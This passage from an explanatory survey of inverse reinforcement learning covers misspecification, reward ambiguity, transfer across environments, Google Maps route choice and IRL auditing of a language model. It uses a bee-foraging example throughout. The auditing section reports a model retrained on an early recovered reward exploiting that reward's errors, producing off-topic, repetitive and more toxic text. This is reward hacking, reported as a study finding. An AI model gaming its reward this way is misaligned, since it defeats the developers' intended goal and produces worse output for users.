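None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Nothing guarantees that even a slight error will give a similar ranking of policies, though Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that it would. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a distance between rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

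The reason is potential shaping, as their three-state example shows. Suppose a bee can fly straight to the heather, where the episode ends, or stop at the clover first. Its true discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.9. Adding 900 to the reward for flying to the clover and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for flying on to the heather makes no difference at 0.9, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the observer can't choose between the original reward and the altered one. At 0.89, though, the alteration adds 900 − 890 = 10 to the value of stopping at the clover, which may be enough to change the best route.

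An error in the transition probabilities has a similar effect when the reward can depend on what the bee finds. Suppose the clover is full 80 per cent of the time but the observer assumes 81 per cent. Adding 190 to the reward for a full patch and subtracting 810 from the reward for an empty one then lowers the average reward by 10, although the observer calculates no change.

These worst cases require enormous hidden rewards. If the alteration at the clover were 0.9 and 1 instead of 900 and 1,000, the error would be only 0.01. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may remove the troublesome pairs, as long as the true reward remains among those allowed. Using a short list of attributes is one such restriction. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the reward, but more accurate models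 reduced them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that some reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, and finds that the learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the expert does.

*Supervised Reward Inference* cites a proof that, when actions are continuous, arbitrarily small errors in the model of behaviour can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward's parameters. A slight systematic error could also hide the small differences in the data that distinguish the weight of distance from the weight of flight time.

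A wrong model of the forager can still fit its behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a minor error about how the task leads to the goal may make it wrong on more than one day. An algorithm that chooses between models only by predictive accuracy would then select the wrong reward.

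### Experts with a known margin of error

The observer can set a limit on how large the experts' mistakes may be instead of modelling them in detail. Kim and colleagues do this without requiring any expert to be optimal. They keep every reward under which each expert's behaviour falls short of optimal by at most a stated amount, ε, which can differ between experts.

In the four-patch example, suppose a bee cares only about sugar, time and predators. If it is optimal, its flight to A implies that its weight on time is between 1 and 1.25 mg per minute. If its choice may be up to 2 mg worse than the best, the range widens to between 0.67 and 1.5 mg. If another bee with the same weights and margin flies to B, the weight must be at least 1 mg, so the two choices together narrow the range to between 1 and 1.5 mg.

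Kim and colleagues prove that adding an expert never enlarges the set, as long as the earlier bounds stay in place. They also give two conditions under which the set closes in on the rewards that an optimal expert would have left. The first is that some mixture of the experts' behaviour is close to optimal and the declared margins are small. The second requires no nearly optimal expert, but the experts must be varied enough that each seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one of them, and the declared margins must be close to the experts' true shortfalls. Maximum-entropy and ranking methods can keep a fixed error even in cases where the first condition makes the new method's error as small as desired. One reason is that fitting by likelihood tends to give a high reward to whatever the experts do often, including their common mistakes.

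All of this depends on the declared margins. If a margin is too small, it can exclude the true reward. If it is too large, the behaviour barely narrows the range of weights. In the four-patch example, once the margin reaches 6 mg, the bee's flight to A no longer shows that it minds time at all. A biologist can't measure the right margin directly, because it is a shortfall in the bee's own reward, which is still unknown. But they can report how the range of weights grows with the margin, so that readers can see how close to optimal the bee must be for the conclusion to hold.

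## When does it matter which of the possible rewards is recovered?

Even a careful observer usually ends up with a range of possible weights. Whether that is a problem depends on how the recovered reward will be used. A very rough estimate is enough to copy a bee in the same meadow, but predicting its behaviour in a changed meadow requires a more accurate one. Explaining what the bee values requires the true exchange rates between the attributes.

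In the four-patch example, bees that mind time, distance or wind all fly to A, so a robot that maximises any of their rewards also flies to A. The designer doesn't need to know which reward is the bee's, because a learner that matches the expert's attribute totals also matches its value, as Abbeel and Ng proved. But the reward does matter to a biologist who wants to know how much sugar the bee would give up to save a minute. The answer is 1.1 mg if the bee minds time, and none if it minds distance or wind.

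### When the meadow changes

Suppose a beekeeper moves the hive. The trips to A and D become three minutes and one kilometre longer, but more sheltered, with a wind exposure of 2 instead of 4. The trip to C becomes a kilometre shorter but two minutes slower, because part of it now runs straight into the wind, and its exposure stays at 10. The trip to B doesn't change. The three bees now value the patches as follows:

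| Bee | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minds time | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 | −1.3 |
| Minds distance | 4 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| Minds wind | 24 | 16 | 14 | 20 |

Each bee now prefers a different patch. A learner that has recovered the reward of the bee that minds wind flies to A. It loses 14 mg compared with C if the bee really minds distance, but only 2.1 mg if the bee really minds time.

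A wrong estimate can lose far more when the risk from predators changes, because the original choice of A put no upper limit on p, the weight on risk. Suppose two bees mind distance equally, but one has p = 2 and the other has p = 1,000. If the hive stays where it was and hornets settle near A, raising the risk there from 1 to 1.5 in a thousand, the first bee should still fly to A, which beats B and C by 1 mg. The second should leave, because A is now 498 mg worse than B or C. A learner that takes p to be 1,000 when it is 2 would therefore leave A and lose 1 mg, while one that makes the opposite mistake would stay and lose 498 mg.

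### How far apart are two rewards?

To measure how wrong a recovered reward is, we need a distance that ignores differences that don't affect behaviour. Euclidean distance includes them. In the hive-and-flower problem, the reward with v = 0 in both states and the reward with v = 10 at the flower produce identical behaviour, but their four entries differ by −9, 0, 1 and 10, which gives a Euclidean distance of 13.5.

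In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) remove the shaping before measuring distance. They take the difference between the two rewards, subtract the shaping term closest to it, and measure the length of what remains. Here the difference is itself a shaping term, so the distance is zero.

The result holds only for one environment, because shaping terms depend on the transition probabilities. If a gust turns back one outward flight in five, no shaping term exactly matches the difference between the same two rewards, and they are 0.99 apart. Only a constant is a shaping term under all transition probabilities, and the rewards are still about 13.5 apart after subtracting the best-fitting constant.

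This measure still distinguishes rewards that differ only in scale, since a soft-optimal expert with doubled rewards behaves more consistently. Skalse and Abate studied misspecification using a distance from the STARC family. It removes the shaping and then rescales both rewards to the same length, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance.

### What theory guarantees in a new environment

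Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved that a recovered reward works exactly across a whole range of new transition probabilities only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues gave a rank condition for when experts in two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, but it assumes perfect knowledge of both experts' policies. With limited footage of the experts, a learner can only find a reward under which they are nearly optimal.

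An example in the 2024 paper shows that a learner could recover the opposite of the true reward even when the rank condition holds. An agent moves between two places and gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in one of them. In the first environment, chance alone decides where it goes next. In the second, one of its actions slightly changes the odds, which is enough to satisfy the rank condition. But the agent has so little influence that it would behave almost identically under the opposite reward, so the experts in both environments would look nearly optimal for either reward. In a third environment, where the agent's actions matter, planning with the opposite reward loses about 4.81 (counting the entropy bonus), when the total discounted reward can't exceed 10.

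Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. If an expert is nearly optimal under the recovered reward, that reward must be close to the true one apart from shaping. The possible rewards then form a narrow band, which runs in the direction of that environment's shaping terms. A second environment gives a second band, and the recovered reward has to lie where the two overlap. Bands that cross at a wide angle have a small overlap, while nearly parallel bands have a long one. The loss in any new environment is then at most

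K · e / sin²(θ/2),

where e is the most that either expert falls short of optimal under the recovered reward, and K is a constant that depends on the problem. The angle θ is the smallest one between the two sets of shaping terms, leaving aside the constants that they share.

In the hive-and-flower problem, still air and a gust that turns back one outward flight in five give an angle of only 4.2 degrees. If the gust instead turns back one in a hundred, the angle falls to 0.2 degrees and the limit on the loss is about 480 times higher.

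K can be very large. For a soft-optimal expert with five actions and γ = 0.9, one factor of K is 5¹², or about 244 million. The limit describes the worst case, so a high limit doesn't mean that a reward will transfer badly. In simulations on a grid of 36 cells, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds gave larger angles, and the recovered rewards then worked better under a south wind and on a grid with rearranged controls. The method needed a lot of data, and the simulations used up to a million demonstrations per expert.

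With a single expert, the guarantee covers only environments similar to the one in which the expert was observed. More demonstrations reduce part of the possible loss, but not the rest, which depends on how much the shaping terms of the new environment differ from those of the old one.

### Acting on the average reward

A learner without a second environment still has to choose a reward to act on. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* compares three ways of doing so. Many algorithms take any feasible reward and act as if it were the true one. A cautious learner instead minimises the largest loss it could suffer under any feasible reward. The paper recommends minimising the average loss across all feasible rewards.

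These rules can disagree even when the three bees are the only candidates. After the hive moves, a learner that takes any feasible reward may fly to A, B or C. The cautious learner flies to B, where it loses at most 8 mg, compared with 10 mg at C and 14 mg at A. A learner that counts the three bees equally flies to C, where the average loss is 3.9 mg, compared with 5.3 mg at B and 5.4 mg at A.

The average loss is easy to minimise because a policy's value is linear in the reward. Its average value over a set of rewards therefore equals its value under the set's average reward, or centroid, so the learner can average the rewards first and then plan once.

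The centroid depends on how the learner weights the feasible rewards. The paper proves that weighting every reward between −1 and 1 equally can favour some policies before anyone has observed the expert. It instead limits the state values and penalties that generate the feasible rewards, which gives equal weight to every policy that picks one action per state.

For a soft-optimal expert, the positive and negative shaping terms then cancel in the average, so the centroid is the logarithm of the policy, which is also the reward given by the convention v = 0. For an optimal expert, the shaping terms also cancel, and every rejected action has the same average penalty. After rescaling, the expert's own action has a reward of 1 in each state the expert visits, and every other action there has a reward of 0. Estimating this centroid requires little footage. If a bee passes through 20 states and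 reaches the rarest on one trip in ten, 60 filmed trips give the exact centroid with 95 per cent probability.

A learner with this reward repeats the expert's actions wherever it can. In the four-patch example, flying to A earns 1 and the other trips earn 0, so the learner keeps flying to A even after the hive moves or the hornets arrive. With an unrestricted reward, the value of one patch is unrelated to the value of any other. Describing the patches by a list of attributes lets a learner apply what it saw at one patch to another.

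The paper's simulations show the same tendency. The expert moved around a grid of 100 cells, and the learner then acted in a grid where each direction key moved it the opposite way and some cells were sometimes forbidden. The learner behaved very much like a policy designed to reproduce the expert's visits. The researchers compared the learner with this policy rather than scoring it with a known reward, so the simulations don't show how well it would have served the expert's aims.

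Justin Fu and colleagues had already considered using the logarithm of the policy as a reward when they developed adversarial IRL. They added assumptions because that reward could fail in new environments. The argument for the centroid is that it minimises the average error when no such assumptions are available. Kim and colleagues use a related idea to choose among the rewards that are consistent with the behaviour of imperfect experts.

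### Route choice

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) divided two weeks of trips by date, fitted the Google Maps reward to one set and tested it on the other. The reward's attributes included predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type. A recommended route counted as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly.

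The worldwide driving model got 49.6 per cent of routes right, compared with 42.8 per cent for a model that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and scooters in nine test cities, the share rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent.

Among methods that allow for mistakes, the choice of algorithm made little difference. With the most flexible reward, Bayesian IRL, maximum entropy and the researchers' own method got between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent of driving routes right in the nine cities. A margin method got 46.8 per cent.

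The form of the reward mattered more. A weighted sum of attributes got 45.5 per cent with the researchers' method, and most of the improvement over this came from giving each road segment its own parameter. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. This improved the routes, but it doesn't mean that drivers prefer roads with gates, and the parameter doesn't help on any other road.

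Rewards fitted in one region also predicted routes less well in other regions. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to local preferences, although the same effect could arise if the rewards absorbed local map errors. They acknowledge that some learned rewards will not reflect what travellers want.

According to Tran and colleagues, held-out trips test how well a model predicts the same population on the same network, and trips from elsewhere test whether it transfers. To check whether a method has recovered preferences, researchers need an actual intervention or data generated from known weights. By that standard, the accuracy figures for Google Maps support only a claim about prediction. Their review, which searched for studies up to August 2026, found limited evidence from transport research on actual interventions and on transfer across networks.

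If none of the recorded trips involved a toll, they can't show how many extra minutes a driver would accept to save a pound, so they can't be used to predict how drivers would respond to a new toll. Predicting the effect of closing a busy road requires more than drivers' true preferences, because diverted drivers slow down traffic elsewhere. Tran and colleagues point out that it also requires a model of how travellers affect one another.

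### The reward behind a language model's training

Researchers have also used IRL to infer the objective a language model has learned in training. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) did this with a margin method and found that the reward was not identifiable. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used Bayesian IRL and trained the expert themselves so that they knew the true reward.

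They used reinforcement learning to make a model's text less toxic, with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. For each prompt, they collected one continuation from the trained model and one from the original. They assumed that the trained model's text usually had the higher reward, and used the Bradley–Terry model to fit the reward as a weighted sum of attributes. The attributes were the numbers in the model's internal representation of a text, so no weight corresponds to a named quality such as politeness. They processed the pairs in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

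Five rounds left a far smaller volume of plausible weights than a single round, although their accuracy was similar, so accuracy alone was not a measure of how ambiguous the reward was. The remaining volume is probably an underestimate, because the method treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others. When two attributes have a correlation of 0.99, this can understate the variance of each weight by a factor of about 50.

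The strongest test was to retrain the original model on the recovered reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to exploit the reward's errors. Its texts went off topic, repeated themselves or broke off, and ended up more toxic than those of models trained on later rewards. With rewards from the second round onwards, toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward, and the texts stayed fluent.

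Optimising a learned reward can take a model into a new setting even when the task and environment stay the same. Training pushes the model towards texts unlike any in the pairs used to learn the reward, and rewards that rank those pairs almost equally well can disagree about the new texts.

Bou and colleagues also found that the uncertainty of the reward rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.99. This is partly a result of using a linear model, in which unusual attribute values multiply any error in the weights, but an auditor can still use the uncertainty to judge when not to trust a score. All the models they tested had eight billion parameters or fewer, and their main test had a single aim, whereas real training may combine many.

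### Is the ambiguity tolerable?

Barnes and colleagues mention the ambiguity of the reward only in a footnote, which seems reasonable for route recommendations. The model serves similar travellers on the same roads, a poor route usually delays a traveller by a few minutes, and new trips can reveal the mistake. Rolland and colleagues likewise found a wrong reward that still produced the right behaviour under a new wind pattern.

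The argument for treating the ambiguity as a hazard is that an optimiser searches for whatever has the highest learned reward, rather than sampling situations at random. This search favours behaviour whose learned reward is too high. The first-round reward in the language-model experiment failed in this way.

Predictive accuracy in the old setting can't show whether the ambiguity matters, since bees with p = 2 and p = 1,000 make the same choice until the hornets arrive. A better check is to plan under many feasible rewards before acting on one. If the same patch is best under all of them, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that decision. If not, the learner can compare the possible losses. With hornets near A, a bee that minds distance loses at most 2 mg of sugar by moving to B, whatever its weight on risk, while the possible loss from staying at A has no upper limit.
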